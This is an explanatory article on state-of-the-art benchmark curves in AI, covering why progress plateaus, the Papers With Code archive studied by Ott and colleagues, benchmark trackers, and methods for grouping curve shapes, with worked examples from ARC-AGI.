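# Large-scale studies of state-of-the-art progress curves and benchmark stagnation

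## What a state-of-the-art curve is and why it goes flat

A benchmark in artificial intelligence is a fixed set of problems with known answers, along with a rule for scoring a system's answers, that researchers use to compare systems. The state of the art (SOTA) is the best score reported so far on a benchmark, and a state-of-the-art curve plots that score over time. Researchers have collected these curves for thousands of benchmarks to learn how often progress stops, how soon, and why.

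*AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) traces the practice to work on handwriting recognition around 1960. Several American laboratories had methods for reading letters and digits, but only the inventors had tested them. At Bell Labs, Highleyman and Kamentsky collected 1,800 characters by having 50 people write out the alphabet and the ten digits. Highleyman later offered copies to anyone who paid for copying and postage. The inventors of one method had reported 78.4% accuracy, but it got 19.6% on the shared characters. One of those inventors, Bledsoe, then trained his program on the handwriting of 40 of the 50 writers and tested it on the other ten.

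Those ten writers made up a test set, which is a set of problems that a system must not have seen in training. The metric is the scoring rule, such as accuracy, the share of problems a system gets right. A metric can be a rough summary. The overall score on GLUE, a well-known collection of nine language tasks, is a plain average of the task scores, a choice that *State-of-the-Art*, an article on benchmarking culture, describes as somewhat arbitrary. A leaderboard is a public table that ranks systems by the metric. Any reported result is an attempt, and an attempt is a record if it beats every earlier attempt on the same benchmark and metric.

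### Six results and the curve they make

ARC-AGI-2, a puzzle test from March 2025, is a convenient example because its record score rose sharply in under a year. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the system must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. It gets two tries per grid and no credit for a nearly correct answer. ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the test, scores commercial models on a "semi-private" set of 120 unpublished puzzles.

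The table shows six of its scores, selected from a longer leaderboard. The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI* reports the scores for Grok 4 and GPT-5. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a survey of the puzzles by Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026), reports the last two.

| Date | System | Score | Record? | Height of the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 8.6% | yes | 8.6% |
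| July 2025 | Grok 4 | about 16% | yes | about 16% |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 9.9% | no | about 16% |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.6% | no | about 16% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% | yes | 54.2% |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% | yes | 84.6% |

The last column is the SOTA curve, which is a running maximum. If attempt *i* has date *tᵢ* and score *sᵢ*, the height of the curve at time *t* is the largest *sᵢ* among all attempts with *tᵢ* ≤ *t*. (For an error rate, where lower is better, researchers flip the sign first.) The curve looks like a staircase. It rises at each new record and otherwise stays flat, even when later systems score lower. GPT-5, for example, scored well below Grok 4 and did not change the curve.

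This can make a period of progress look like stagnation. On the older and easier ARC-AGI-1, the leader in mid-2025 was still o3-preview, an early version of an OpenAI model, with 75.7% at a cost of $200 per puzzle. The version of o3 that OpenAI released scored 60.8%. In August, GPT-5 scored 65.7%, as The Decoder reported, ten points below the record at roughly a four-hundredth of the cost. That is progress for anyone who pays for computing, but these results don't change the SOTA curve because it doesn't show cost.

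The curve also doesn't show how many people tried. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that a public contest on ARC-AGI-2 in 2025 drew 15,154 entries from 1,455 teams. The winner reached 24%, the runner-up 16.5% and the fifth-placed team 6.5%, but only the winner's score sets the final height of the contest's curve. That curve has to stay separate from the one in the table, because the contest used a different set of 120 puzzles and limited the computing power. A level stretch looks the same whether thousands of teams fell short or nobody entered. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) addresses this in its example plots by drawing the records as a line and every reported result as a dot.

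An incomplete list of results also tends to make plateaus look longer than they were. The six results above show a flat stretch from July to December 2025, but including Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 37.6% in November, shortens it by a month. Even specialists have trouble keeping up. The survey by Vahdati and colleagues gives the top score on ARC-AGI-2 as 54.2% in a table, 68.8% in the abstract and 84.6% in the introduction, presumably because the record changed while they were writing.

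### Three causes of a plateau, and the pause

A plateau is a stretch of time without a new record. Ott and colleagues, who studied 3,765 benchmarks in a public archive, name three possible causes of a long one:

- The score has reached the benchmark's inherent ceiling, which they call saturation.
- Technical capability has stopped improving ("technological stagnation").
- Researchers have lost interest in the benchmark ("research intensity stagnation").

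All three produce the same horizontal line, and their label for the shape, "saturation/stagnation", leaves the cause open.

The ceiling is the highest score a perfect system could get, and it is often below 100%. Ott and colleagues point out that wrong labels in the test set alone can lower it. Suppose a test has 1,000 photographs and 30 of them are labelled wrongly. A system that recognises every object correctly scores 97%. A system that scores 98% must have matched at least ten of the wrong labels, which makes its score suspicious.

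Headroom is the distance between the current record and the ceiling. On ARC-AGI-2 the ceiling should be close to 100%, since Chollet and colleagues report that at least two human testers solved each puzzle. Gemini 3 Deep Think's 84.6% therefore left about 15 points of headroom. On ARC-AGI-1 the same system scored above 96%, which left less than four points. When a curve goes flat, we can use headroom to distinguish a stall in methods from saturation. We need the individual results as well as the record to distinguish a stall from lost interest, because methods have stalled only if people are still trying them.

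Some plateaus are temporary. Ott and colleagues describe a pattern of stagnation followed by a burst, in which a curve stays flat or nearly flat and then rises sharply. Nobody can tell that such a plateau is temporary until a new record ends it.

Progress on ARC-AGI-1 was slow for years and then sped up. In June 2024 ARC Prize (2024) launched a competition worth over a million dollars, declaring that "AGI progress has stalled" (AGI is artificial general intelligence). It cited the record, which had risen from 20% when the test came out in 2019 to only 34% nearly five years later, a slow climb rather than a plateau. The test's ceiling could not be the reason, since two people who tried the private puzzles had scored 97% and 98%. ARC Prize's *3-Month Update* (2024) reported a record of 46% by September. The record reached 55.5% by the end of the contest, and ARC Prize declared progress "no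 longer stalled". Less than two years after the launch, systems had passed 96%.

The cause of the slow years is harder to settle. ARC Prize credits the later progress to new types of method, including test-time training, in which a model gets a short round of extra training on a puzzle's examples before it answers. That would mean progress had been slow because the right methods were missing. But the prize money also attracted 1,430 teams and 17,789 entries, and ARC Prize knew of at least seven well-funded start-ups that had shifted their priorities to the test. The new ideas and new people arrived in the same six months, and the extra people may have produced some of the ideas. The curve alone doesn't show how much of the earlier slowness was due to a lack of attention.

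Statisticians call data censored when they stop before the outcome is known. A study whose data ended in June 2024 would have counted ARC-AGI-1 among the curves that had slowed and not recovered, because the recovery came later. Censoring also affects counts of abandoned benchmarks. Ott and colleagues class a benchmark as "disbanded" from the year in which its results stop. Their count is highest for 2021, and they warn that this is probably partly because their data end in mid-2022, since a benchmark with no new results for a year and a half may still get one the month after.

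### Why the cause matters

If a curve goes flat because scores are near the test's ceiling, researchers need a new test. Ott and colleagues warn that continuing to use the old one can give misleading results, because the remaining gains come increasingly from tuning systems to its quirks. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that designers choose problems on which the best current models initially score between 0.1% and 10%. It treats a test as useless if the top model already scores 80% at launch.

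Unlike saturation or abandonment of a benchmark, a stall in methods is a finding about AI. In 2024, ARC Prize argued from such a stall that larger language models trained on more data would not learn new skills and that the field needed new architectures or algorithms. This argument requires a curve that slowed despite room to improve and serious effort. A flat curve on a saturated or abandoned benchmark would not support it.

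When developers lose interest in a benchmark, its curve can go flat even if models keep improving. MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, were for years standard items in the reports that accompany new models. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) records that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 publish no score on either. The missing scores are not evidence that these models are bad at exams. The same paper cautions that they don't prove saturation either, since a developer may leave a test out to save money or to present a model in a better light. Saturation can also lead to lost interest. Several models had already passed 90% on MMLU, which left little room for improvement, and developers moved to harder tests. The MMLU curve would now stay flat even if every new model beat the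 old record, because nobody reports the scores.

### Several meanings of "saturation" and "stagnation"

Researchers define "stagnation" and "saturation" differently. Ott and colleagues use both terms to describe a record over time, and saturation means that the benchmark's ceiling has stopped the record from rising. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, instead compare the top models at one moment. They call a benchmark saturated if those models are statistically indistinguishable and close to its apparent ceiling, and stagnated if they are indistinguishable but not close to it. If five models score within a point of each other while the record rises every few months, Akhtar and colleagues would call this stagnation, while Ott and colleagues would call it steady growth.

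Others call a benchmark saturated when models reach human performance. ARC Prize wrote in 2024 that most benchmarks "rapidly saturate to human performance-level". Akhtar and colleagues object that a benchmark can remain useful after models pass the human score, because there may still be measurable differences between them. The human score also depends on how it is measured. On ARC-AGI-2, the average individual tester gets 60%, but panels of testers together solve every task, so a model with 84.6% is well above human level by the first measure and well below it by the second. *AI Agents Are Coming*, an article on AI in psychiatry and counselling, uses an even looser definition, under which benchmarks are saturated once systems have passed their critical thresholds for success or failure. Because these definitions differ, two studies can report very different shares of saturated benchmarks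 without either being wrong.

From here on, "plateau" means any stretch without a new record, whatever the cause. "Saturation" is a plateau at or near the ceiling, and "technical stagnation" is a plateau that occurs because methods have stopped improving even though scores could still rise. "Lost interest" is what Ott and colleagues call research intensity stagnation. "Score compression" means that the top models' scores differ by less than measurement error, whether or not the record is still rising.

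## Counting results for 3,765 benchmarks in a public archive

Ott and colleagues took their data from Papers With Code, a website that linked machine learning papers to their code and collected the scores they reported. In *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible*, López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca (2026) describe the site as a widely used reference that launched in 2018 and let both authors and third parties submit results. The site also had software that extracted scores from tables in papers on arXiv, a public server for research papers. Ott and colleagues call Papers With Code the largest collection of AI benchmark results by a wide margin.

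With so many results in one place, researchers could count how many benchmarks people still use, how many get new records each year and how many have stopped receiving new results. These counts depend on how complete the archive was, and it had large gaps.

### Turning the website into a dataset

The scores came from several thousand contributors, who often used different names for the same thing. *A curated, ontology-based, large-scale knowledge graph of artificial intelligence tasks and benchmarks* (Blagec, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) describes how the same research group in Vienna cleaned up the scores and built the Intelligence Task Ontology (ITO), a database that files each result under a task, a dataset and a metric. An ontology here is a hierarchy of categories with defined links between them. ITO has 16 top-level categories, such as language, vision and audio. A task can belong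 to more than one, so answering questions about an image counts as both language and vision.

Contributors had typed more than 800 different metric labels, sometimes more than 60 for a single metric. The curators merged these into a standard hierarchy and named metrics after their Wikipedia articles where that made sense. The whole curation took two experts several months. Without it, many curves would be wrong. If half of a benchmark's results are labeled "accuracy" and the other half "acc.", a program draws two curves, each missing the records on the other.

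Ott and colleagues also had to determine whether higher or lower values were better for each metric. Contributors had used 662 metrics consistently, but had listed another 87 as higher-is-better in some places and lower-is-better in others, and the researchers resolved these conflicts by hand. A mistake would create a false plateau. If the error rate on a benchmark fell from 10% to 8% and then to 5%, a program that treated higher values as better would keep 10% as the record and show no progress.

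The paper is inconsistent about when its data end. It gives the range of its records as 2008 to mid-2021, but it also states that the data come from an export of 30 July 2022, and it puts the cutoff at mid-2022 when it discusses abandoned benchmarks. The version of ITO that Blagec and colleagues describe ended in August 2021, so "mid-2021" may be left over from an earlier draft. Depending on which end date is right, the counts for 2021 cover either the full year or about half of it.

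### Half of the benchmarks have almost no history

The study covers the two largest fields in the archive, language and computer vision. It includes every benchmark with at least one reported result.

| | Language | Vision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks with at least one result | 1,318 | 2,447 | 3,765 |
| Benchmarks with results at three or more dates | 661 (50%) | 1,274 (52%) | 1,935 (51%) |
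| Tasks with at least one result | 346 | 601 | 947 |
| Tasks with results at three or more dates | 197 (57%) | 386 (64%) | 583 (62%) |
| Active benchmarks in 2020, the peak year | 432 | 1,100 | 1,532 |

The other 1,830 benchmarks have results at only one or two dates, too few to show whether progress has stopped. Ott and colleagues conclude that many benchmarks never found users, but they acknowledge that gaps in the archive may exaggerate the number.

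This makes it hard to say what share of benchmarks has stagnated. Including the 1,830 makes the share very high, but most of them never showed any progress in the first place. Excluding them limits the estimate to benchmarks that researchers chose to return to. The sample was smaller still when the study sorted curves by shape, because only 654 benchmarks had the required five or more records over at least a year.

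A benchmark is active in a given year if it gets any new result that year, whether or not the result is a record. The number of active benchmarks began to rise in 2013, grew fastest around 2017 and 2018, and then slowed before levelling off in 2020, more clearly in language than in vision. Even at that peak, active benchmarks made up only a third of the language benchmarks in the archive and 45% of the vision benchmarks.

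We shouldn't read much into the 2020 peak. If the records do end in mid-2021, they cover only half of that year, so it would look less active however much research was being done. A later cutoff would help, but contributors may take months to enter a new paper's results, which would make the latest period in any archive look less active than it was.

### The lifecycle map

To show how benchmarks come and go, Ott and colleagues drew what they call a lifecycle map. It puts each benchmark into one of four classes every year:

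- **New:** the benchmark gets its first result.
- **Reporting SOTA:** an established benchmark gets at least one new record.
- **No SOTA or no results:** an established benchmark gets results but no record, or gets no results at all.
- **Disbanded:** the benchmark gets no results from this year onwards.

For example, a benchmark that gets its first result in 2016 is classed as new that year. If it has new records in 2017 and 2018, it is in the SOTA class for those two years. If it has only a few lower scores in 2019, it is in the third class that year, and if it has no results after that, it counts as disbanded from 2020. The map leaves out benchmarks with fewer than three results and tasks with only one benchmark.

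Researchers created new language benchmarks much faster from 2015 to 2018, especially for question answering, information extraction, text classification and summarisation. They created fewer in 2020, mostly for inference and reasoning. Many language benchmarks had no new record from 2019 onwards, and these were not concentrated in particular kinds of task. In vision, by contrast, image classification and semantic segmentation (labelling each part of an image) were among the earliest tasks and were still getting new records well into 2021.

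The third class includes both benchmarks on which teams tried and failed to beat the record and benchmarks that nobody attempted all year, so it can't be used to distinguish lost interest from other causes of a plateau. A researcher could split the class in two using the underlying data, which include attempts that set no record, but the published map doesn't show this split.

Records never stopped altogether for any language task once it was established, even though they did on many individual benchmarks. This indirectly suggests that benchmarks often stagnated because researchers kept working on the same task but moved to a newer benchmark. For example, VQA, a test of answering questions about images, has two consecutive versions, and the published example curve for version 1 covers five models from October 2015 to April 2017. If researchers then switched to version 2, the old curve would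 go flat even as results on the task kept improving.

The count of disbanded benchmarks for 2021 is probably too high because the data end in mid-2022. If results arrive at random times at an average rate of *λ* a year, the chance of seeing none in *T* years is e^(−*λT*). A benchmark that is still in use and averages one result a year therefore has about a 1% chance of having no results between the start of 2018 and mid-2022, which would make it count as disbanded from the start of 2018. The chance of it counting as disbanded is 22% from the start of 2021 and 61% from the start of 2022.

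The class therefore means something different in each year. A benchmark with no results since 2017 has very likely been abandoned, but it was too early to tell for one that had its last result in 2021. A fairer comparison would give every benchmark the same waiting time, for example by calling it inactive after two full years without a result and leaving out the last two years of data.

### A third of the records, more or less

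Ott and colleagues checked how much the archive had missed. They picked ten language datasets and ten vision datasets at random and used Google Scholar to find every paper that had introduced or cited one of them, 7,595 in all. They then read a random sample of 365 citing papers to see whether each reported a result on the benchmark and, if so, whether that result was a record at the time.

Of the 365 papers, 14 (3.84%) held a record. If the same share applies to the whole collection of 7,595 papers, about 291 of them hold records. Papers With Code had records from 95 papers on these datasets, which is 32.6% of 291. The estimate that the archive captured about a third of all records comes from this ratio.

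This estimate rests on only 14 of the 365 sampled papers. The researchers chose their sample size for a margin of error of five percentage points, which is reasonable for a share near one half but is larger than the 3.8% found here. A standard 95% confidence interval for 14 out of 365 runs from about 2.3% to 6.3%, which corresponds to between 175 and 481 papers with records, or coverage of 20% to 54%. The true range is probably wider, because the sample covers only 20 datasets and the archive may cover some datasets much better than others.

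The paper's description of the check is also ambiguous. According to the paper, the researchers looked for results that were records at the time and were missing from Papers With Code. If all 14 papers were missing from the archive, the 291 must be added to the 95, and coverage drops to 95/386, or about a quarter.

In an incomplete archive, some results look like records only because an earlier, better result is missing. If any of the 95 papers were false records of this kind, the estimate further overstates how many real records the archive captured.

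Ott and colleagues consider this coverage good enough for aggregate analysis, citing an earlier study that found the omitted papers mostly had few citations. That finding is somewhat reassuring for studying which benchmarks were popular, since a sample of a third can still rank them roughly, but much less so for studying plateaus. A rarely cited paper can still set a record that ends a plateau, and if the archive misses that paper, the plateau will appear to continue.

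### How missing records create false plateaus

Suppose the record on a benchmark improves twice a year on average, at random times. In a complete archive, the chance that a given two-year period contains no record is e^(−4), or about 2%. If the archive keeps only a random third of the records, it shows an average of 1.3 in two years instead of four, and the chance that the period appears to contain no record rises to 26%. The table repeats this calculation for the range of coverage consistent with the audit.

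| Share of records in the archive | Records shown in two years, on average | Chance of a two-year gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.0 | 2% |
| 54% | 2.2 | 12% |
| 33% | 1.3 | 26% |
| 25% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 20% | 0.8 | 45% |

If 1,000 benchmarks all improved at this steady pace, we would expect a complete archive to show about 18 flat curves in a given two-year period. An archive with only a third of the records would show about 264, even though none of the benchmarks had stalled. The chance of at least one such gap is higher over a longer history.

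These figures assume that records arrive independently and that the archive misses them independently. Neither assumption is likely to be exactly true. Several records may follow soon after a new method appears, and the archive may miss years of a benchmark's records if the only person entering them stops. Both kinds of clustering make long gaps more common than in the table.

Missing records can also change the shape of a curve. If the record rises in four equal steps from 80% to 88% but the archive has only the first and last values, the curve stays flat and then jumps eight points, so steady progress looks like stagnation followed by a burst. The earlier study that Ott and colleagues cite found that Papers With Code was somewhat biased towards recent work. If so, curves have more gaps in their early parts, which could make progress appear to speed up when it didn't.

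The best remedy is to take a sample of long plateaus and search the literature for records that the archive missed. The audit does something similar, but it pools its 20 datasets and doesn't report how many individual plateaus would disappear once the missing records were added. Until somebody checks a large sample of plateaus this way, a long plateau in this archive is weak evidence that progress on the benchmark stopped.

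### The end of Papers With Code

In 2022 Ott and colleagues advised designers of new benchmarks to set up their leaderboards directly on Papers With Code, and they wanted conferences and journals to encourage authors to submit results there. The site had joined Facebook's AI division in 2019 with a promise, quoted by López-Moreno and colleagues, to remain a "neutral, open and free resource". Meta (formerly Facebook) shut the site down in July 2025, according to Codesota's *Papers with Code* (2026). The old address now leads to a list of trending papers at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Codesota presents itself as a successor to Papers With Code and so has an interest in telling the story, but Coursera gives the same month for the closure.

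López-Moreno and colleagues seem too pessimistic in counting historical benchmark tables as part of a loss that is not fully recoverable. Hugging Face's *paperswithcode Archive* offers copies of five datasets from Papers with Code: about 576,000 papers with abstracts, 300,000 links between papers and code, 15,000 dataset descriptions, 8,730 methods and 2,250 rows of evaluation tables. Each evaluation row probably covers a whole task with several leaderboards, since the researchers in Vienna extracted 3,765 benchmarks from the site's data in 2022. They also deposited their cleaned version in a public repository, so others can still check the study.

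These copies no longer receive new results, so every benchmark curve drawn from them goes flat by the summer of 2025 at the latest. This is an extreme case of censoring, and anyone who uses the data has to end the curves at the last date of collection.

Hugging Face said it would continue the work on its own platform, but its version is narrower. As López-Moreno and colleagues explain, Papers With Code accepted results from anywhere, whereas Hugging Face requires the model to be publicly available on its site and to work with the evaluation software it supports. Its tables therefore exclude records set by private commercial models. On a benchmark where those models lead, the curve would show a plateau caused only by the submission rules.

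### Trackers in 2025 and 2026

Several projects now collect benchmark results, but their coverage differs greatly. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a common format for reporting scores and a database that is the closest of these projects in breadth to the old archive. By 4 May 2026, the database held more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models on 2,273 benchmarks. Volunteers convert results from papers, leaderboards and the log files of evaluation software. Coverage again depends on who contributes, and it is strongest for tests of single models on text. Five companies account for 23 of the 24 most frequently evaluated systems.

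Different people have reported scores of 63.7 and 48.8 for the same model, LLaMA 65B, on the MMLU exam because they used different evaluation software. The project's database keeps both scores. Anyone who draws a SOTA curve has to decide which one counts, and a 15-point gap is enough to create or remove a record. The details needed to decide are often missing; 98% of the rows do not identify the platform on which the model ran.

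Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, takes almost the opposite approach. It launched its Benchmarking Hub in November 2024 to follow leading models on difficult tests (Epoch AI, 2024). Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks from the hub, with results from 2023 onwards, that Epoch uses in its overall index of model capability. The index covers 264 models. Epoch runs 13 of the benchmarks itself, takes results for 32 from outside leaderboards and relies on the developers' own scores for 14.

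The hub gives priority to the leading models from the main companies, which should leave fewer gaps in the records. Epoch also runs most models several times on its own tests and publishes the settings, which can change a score considerably. Anthropic claimed 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, but Epoch got an average of 55% over 16 runs and attributes the difference to the evaluation settings. Epoch also adjusts scores for the floor set by guessing and the ceiling set by known errors in a test. Ott and colleagues had wanted floors and ceilings for every benchmark, but the data don't exist for most of the archive.

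However, we can't use the hub to estimate how often benchmarks stagnate in general, because its staff choose which ones to include. Epoch AI says it picked its first two tests partly because they were not yet saturated, and it added harder ones as scores rose. A collection chosen this way will contain few of the unadopted benchmarks that made up so much of Papers With Code.

*A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (Ritzert, 2026) describes a tracker for a single field, machine learning on networks of linked data. The tracker uses a language model to extract results from tables in papers, and by mid-October 2026 it had collected 27,723 results on 111 datasets from 885 papers. It found recent results that the field's main hand-kept leaderboard had missed, so even a well-run leaderboard can fall behind. But it can read only papers whose source files are on arXiv, which excludes about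 20% of papers at the three largest machine learning conferences from 2022 to 2024. It may also combine results obtained under different test conditions, which could produce false records.

Codesota also shows historical curves based on the Papers With Code data, but only for a small part of the archive.

| Source | Date of count | Benchmarks or datasets | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ott and colleagues, from Papers With Code | 2022 | 3,765 | language and vision only |
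| Batzner and colleagues | May 2026 | 2,273 | over 200,000 results, 22,235 models |
| Codesota, from Papers With Code | undated | over 140 | over 1,500 results |
| Ritzert | October 2026 | 111 | 27,723 results |
| Epoch AI, benchmarks in its index | 2026 | 59 | 264 models |

The number of benchmarks in a collection is a poor guide to how much we can learn from it about plateaus. The 2021 version of ITO had 26,495 results on 3,633 datasets, or about seven per dataset. Ritzert's leaderboard has a similar number of results on 111 datasets, or about 250 per dataset. Many of these are repeat measurements of the same standard methods rather than separate attempts at the record, but they show that people were still using a dataset during a flat stretch. We need that evidence to rule out lost interest as the cause, and seven results spread over several years often don't provide it.

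## Sorting progress curves by shape

Ott and colleagues distinguish three shapes of progress curve. On ImageNet, where systems name the object in a photograph, the record rose steadily. On UCF101, a set of video clips showing 101 kinds of human action, the record rose at first and then stayed flat for a long time. On PROTEINS, where systems predict what a protein does, the record stayed almost flat and then jumped. They used a program to group the curves and find out how common each shape is.

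### How Ott and colleagues grouped the curves

Many benchmarks have several metrics, and each metric has its own curve. The researchers kept every curve with at least five entries over at least one year, which left 1,079 curves from 654 benchmarks. They then prepared and grouped them as follows:

1. They gave each curve one value per day. On days without a new record they repeated the previous one, which is called forward fill.
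2. They scaled each curve to run from 0 to 1, by subtracting the first record from every value and dividing by the difference between the last record and the first.
3. They stretched or compressed each curve to the same length, about 1,200 points.
4. They grouped the resulting curves with a self-organising map.

A self-organising map is a type of neural network that learns by competition instead of by correcting errors, according to TU Delft's *Self-Organizing Maps*. Here, model curves that start out random compete to match the data. There were presumably three, since the method produced three groups. The program picks a curve from the data, finds the closest model curve and moves it a little towards the data curve. Ott and colleagues repeated this step 50,000 times. By the end, each model curve lies near the average of the data curves for which it is the closest match, and those data curves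 form its group.

In most self-organising maps, the winner's neighbours also move, so similar groups end up side by side. The researchers chose such a narrow neighbourhood that, under the usual bell-shaped weighting, a neighbour moves only about 0.4% as strongly as the winner. Their map therefore works much like ordinary clustering around three averages.

| Shape | Curves | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 460 | 43% |
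| Early flattening | 378 | 35% |
| Flat, then a burst | 241 | 22% |

The paper describes the last two counts as numbers of benchmarks, but the three counts add up to 1,079, so they must be numbers of curves. A benchmark with several metrics can appear more than once, even in different groups.

Ott and colleagues also searched for the curves most similar to three ideal shapes. Their ideal for early flattening is −1/*x*, for *x* from 1 to 50. After scaling, it makes 82% of its total gain in the first 8% of its length. The ideal for a burst is the same curve turned around, so it makes only 8% of its gain in the first 82% of its length. Neither ideal is ever completely flat, so the burst group may include benchmarks on which progress gradually sped up and never stopped.

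### What scaling removes

Consider two invented benchmarks, with four records each to keep the arithmetic short.

| | First record | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark that reaches 90% | 60 | 88 | 89.5 | 90 |
| Benchmark that reaches 40% | 10 | 38 | 39.5 | 40 |
| Either one after scaling | 0 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 1 |

If the records fall on the same dates, the two scaled curves are identical and the program must put them in the same group. But on a test with a ceiling of 91%, a record of 90% means saturation, while a record of 40% leaves 51 points of headroom. The shape can't distinguish a ceiling from a stall in methods because scaling removes the actual score, which is needed to tell them apart.

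Ott and colleagues describe the early-flattening curves as soon approaching "the ceiling of all results", meaning the highest score anyone had reported. They had little choice because they lacked real ceilings for most of the archive, but as a result every curve ends at 1, whether or not the problem is solved.

Scaling also hides the size of the gains. A record that rises evenly from 94.0% to 95.0% has the same shape as one that rises evenly from 10% to 90%, and both count as steady growth.

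The third step removes calendar time. A curve that covers 14 months ends up as wide as one that covers eight years, so "early" means early in that curve's own history. Scores on one benchmark might make most of their gains in six weeks and scores on another in a year, and both curves would appear to flatten equally fast.

The forward fill, as described, covers only the gaps between a curve's entries and doesn't extend the curve from its last record to the end of the data. Suppose a benchmark has five evenly spaced records in its first year, each two points higher than the last, and then none for four years. It counts as steady growth if its curve stops at the last record, but it flattens after a fifth of its history if the curve runs to the end of the data.

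The grouping may therefore miss the plateaus that never ended. A curve could also enter the early-flattening group only if a small record arrived late in its history. Somebody would then still have been reporting results on those benchmarks, so lost interest is a less likely explanation for their slowdown.

### Measuring the size of each step

The distance from the first record to the last also appears in the measure that Ott and colleagues use for individual steps. They define the relative improvement of a new record as

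*rᵢ* = (*Rᵢ* − *Rᵢ₋₁*) / (*M* − *A*)

where *Rᵢ* is the current record, *Rᵢ₋₁* the previous one, *M* the last record and *A* the first. The first record has no value of its own because there is nothing to compare it with. On the benchmark that reaches 90%, the second record has a relative improvement of (88 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.93. The third has 1.5/30 = 0.05, and the fourth has 0.5/30 = 0.02. The benchmark that reaches 40% has exactly the same values.

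Ott and colleagues used this measure to map progress across all tasks in language and vision. In language, relative improvements were modest until 2018, and large ones clustered slightly around 2018 and 2019. They suggest that language models improved sharply in those years while benchmark scores still had room to rise. In vision, they found no simple pattern.

The formula might explain part of the cluster. The relative improvements on a benchmark always add up to 1, so the average step is 0.5 for a curve with three records and 0.1 for a curve with eleven. Benchmarks with few records therefore produce large values even when the gains were small. Many new language benchmarks appeared in 2018 and 2019, and those with only two or three records would have added large steps to the map.

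### How a later burst changes the group

Suppose a new method raises the record on the 40% benchmark to 80%. The range from first to last record grows from 30 points to 70, and the scaled values become 0, 0.40, 0.42, 0.43 and 1. The early jump now makes up less than half of the total gain. If the new record took a long time to arrive, the curve resembles a plateau followed by a burst, and the program would probably move it to that group. The earlier relative improvements also shrink, although the results themselves are the same. The second record's relative improvement falls from 0.93 to 0.40.

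The benchmark that reaches 90% has much less room to change groups, because even a score of 100% would give scaled values of 0, 0.70, 0.74, 0.75 and 1.

If the records are genuine, the 241 benchmarks with burst curves still had room to improve before the burst, so a ceiling can't have caused their earlier slow progress. The 378 early-flattening curves are harder to interpret. Some had probably reached a ceiling, and others may have had a burst after the data ended. A later export of the same archive could therefore move curves from one group to the other.

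### Why three groups

Ott and colleagues don't explain why they chose three groups. They introduce three patterns at the start of the paper and later report three clusters that resemble them. Finding three clusters does little to confirm the patterns, because a map with three model curves divides any data into at most three groups, even data with no natural groups.

The number of groups can affect how common each shape appears to be. Suppose we describe each curve only by the share of its total gain made by the midpoint of its history, and these shares are spread evenly from 0 to 1. With three groups, the program would cut the range at one third and two thirds, and 33% of the curves would land in the group that rises earliest. That group would hold 25% of the curves if there were four groups and 50% if there were two. These percentages would result from the number of groups chosen and not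 from any property of the benchmarks.

Real curves may well form distinct clusters. We could test this by repeating the grouping with different numbers of model curves and different random starts, and checking whether the same benchmarks stay together. Ott and colleagues published each curve's group, so others can compare their results with the original grouping. Records missing from the archive would still distort some of the shapes.

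### What "a large fraction" rests on

The study's abstract states that "a large fraction of benchmarks quickly trends towards near-saturation". This claim rests mainly on the 378 early-flattening curves, or 35% of those that qualified. Because a benchmark can have several curves, these represent at most 58% of the 654 benchmarks with a qualifying curve and at most 10% of the 3,765 in the archive.

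"Quickly" refers to the length of each curve's own history, and "near-saturation" to the highest reported score. In their discussion, the researchers instead use "stagnation/saturation", which fits the evidence better. They add that the effect was especially marked in the recent past. Grouping the curves by shape can't support this, because it removes the dates. Their yearly lifecycle map is better evidence, since it shows that many language benchmarks had no new record from 2019 onwards.

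Akhtar and colleagues make the related criticism that the study describes patterns of saturation without giving a quantitative criterion for when a benchmark is saturated. Readers therefore can't tell from a curve's scores whether it belongs in the group.

The Decoder's *Are we running out of AI benchmarks* stated the claim more strongly. Covering an early version of the study with 1,688 benchmarks, it reported that "a majority of all benchmarks" quickly reach technological stagnation or saturation. It also presented UCF101 as an example of saturation, whereas Ott and colleagues use it to illustrate their combined category of stagnation or saturation and don't say which applies. In the study's final version, curves that flatten early aren't a majority even among the selected curves.

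A safer claim is that about a third of the curves with at least five entries made most of their recorded gains early. It is unclear how many of those benchmarks were close to their ceilings.

### Fitting an S-curve with a free ceiling

Another approach is to fit a formula to the raw scores and let the data determine where the curve levels off. Benchmark scores tend to follow a rough S-shape over time, an observation that *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses to put many benchmarks on one scale. The most common formula for a single benchmark is the logistic curve:

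*y*(*t*) = *L* / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *t*₀)))

Here *k* sets how fast the score grows, *t*₀ is the date at which it reaches half of its final level and grows fastest, and *L* is that final level. The ceiling is "free" if a program estimates *L* from the scores instead of fixing it at 100%. (A fourth parameter can raise the bottom of the curve to the score that guessing would get.)

This preserves the difference that scaling erased. On the two invented benchmarks, a well-behaved fit should estimate *L* at about 90 for one and about 40 for the other. We could then compare each estimate with what we know about the test. If an audit puts the real ceiling at 97% but the fitted curve levels off at 40%, something other than the ceiling is slowing progress.

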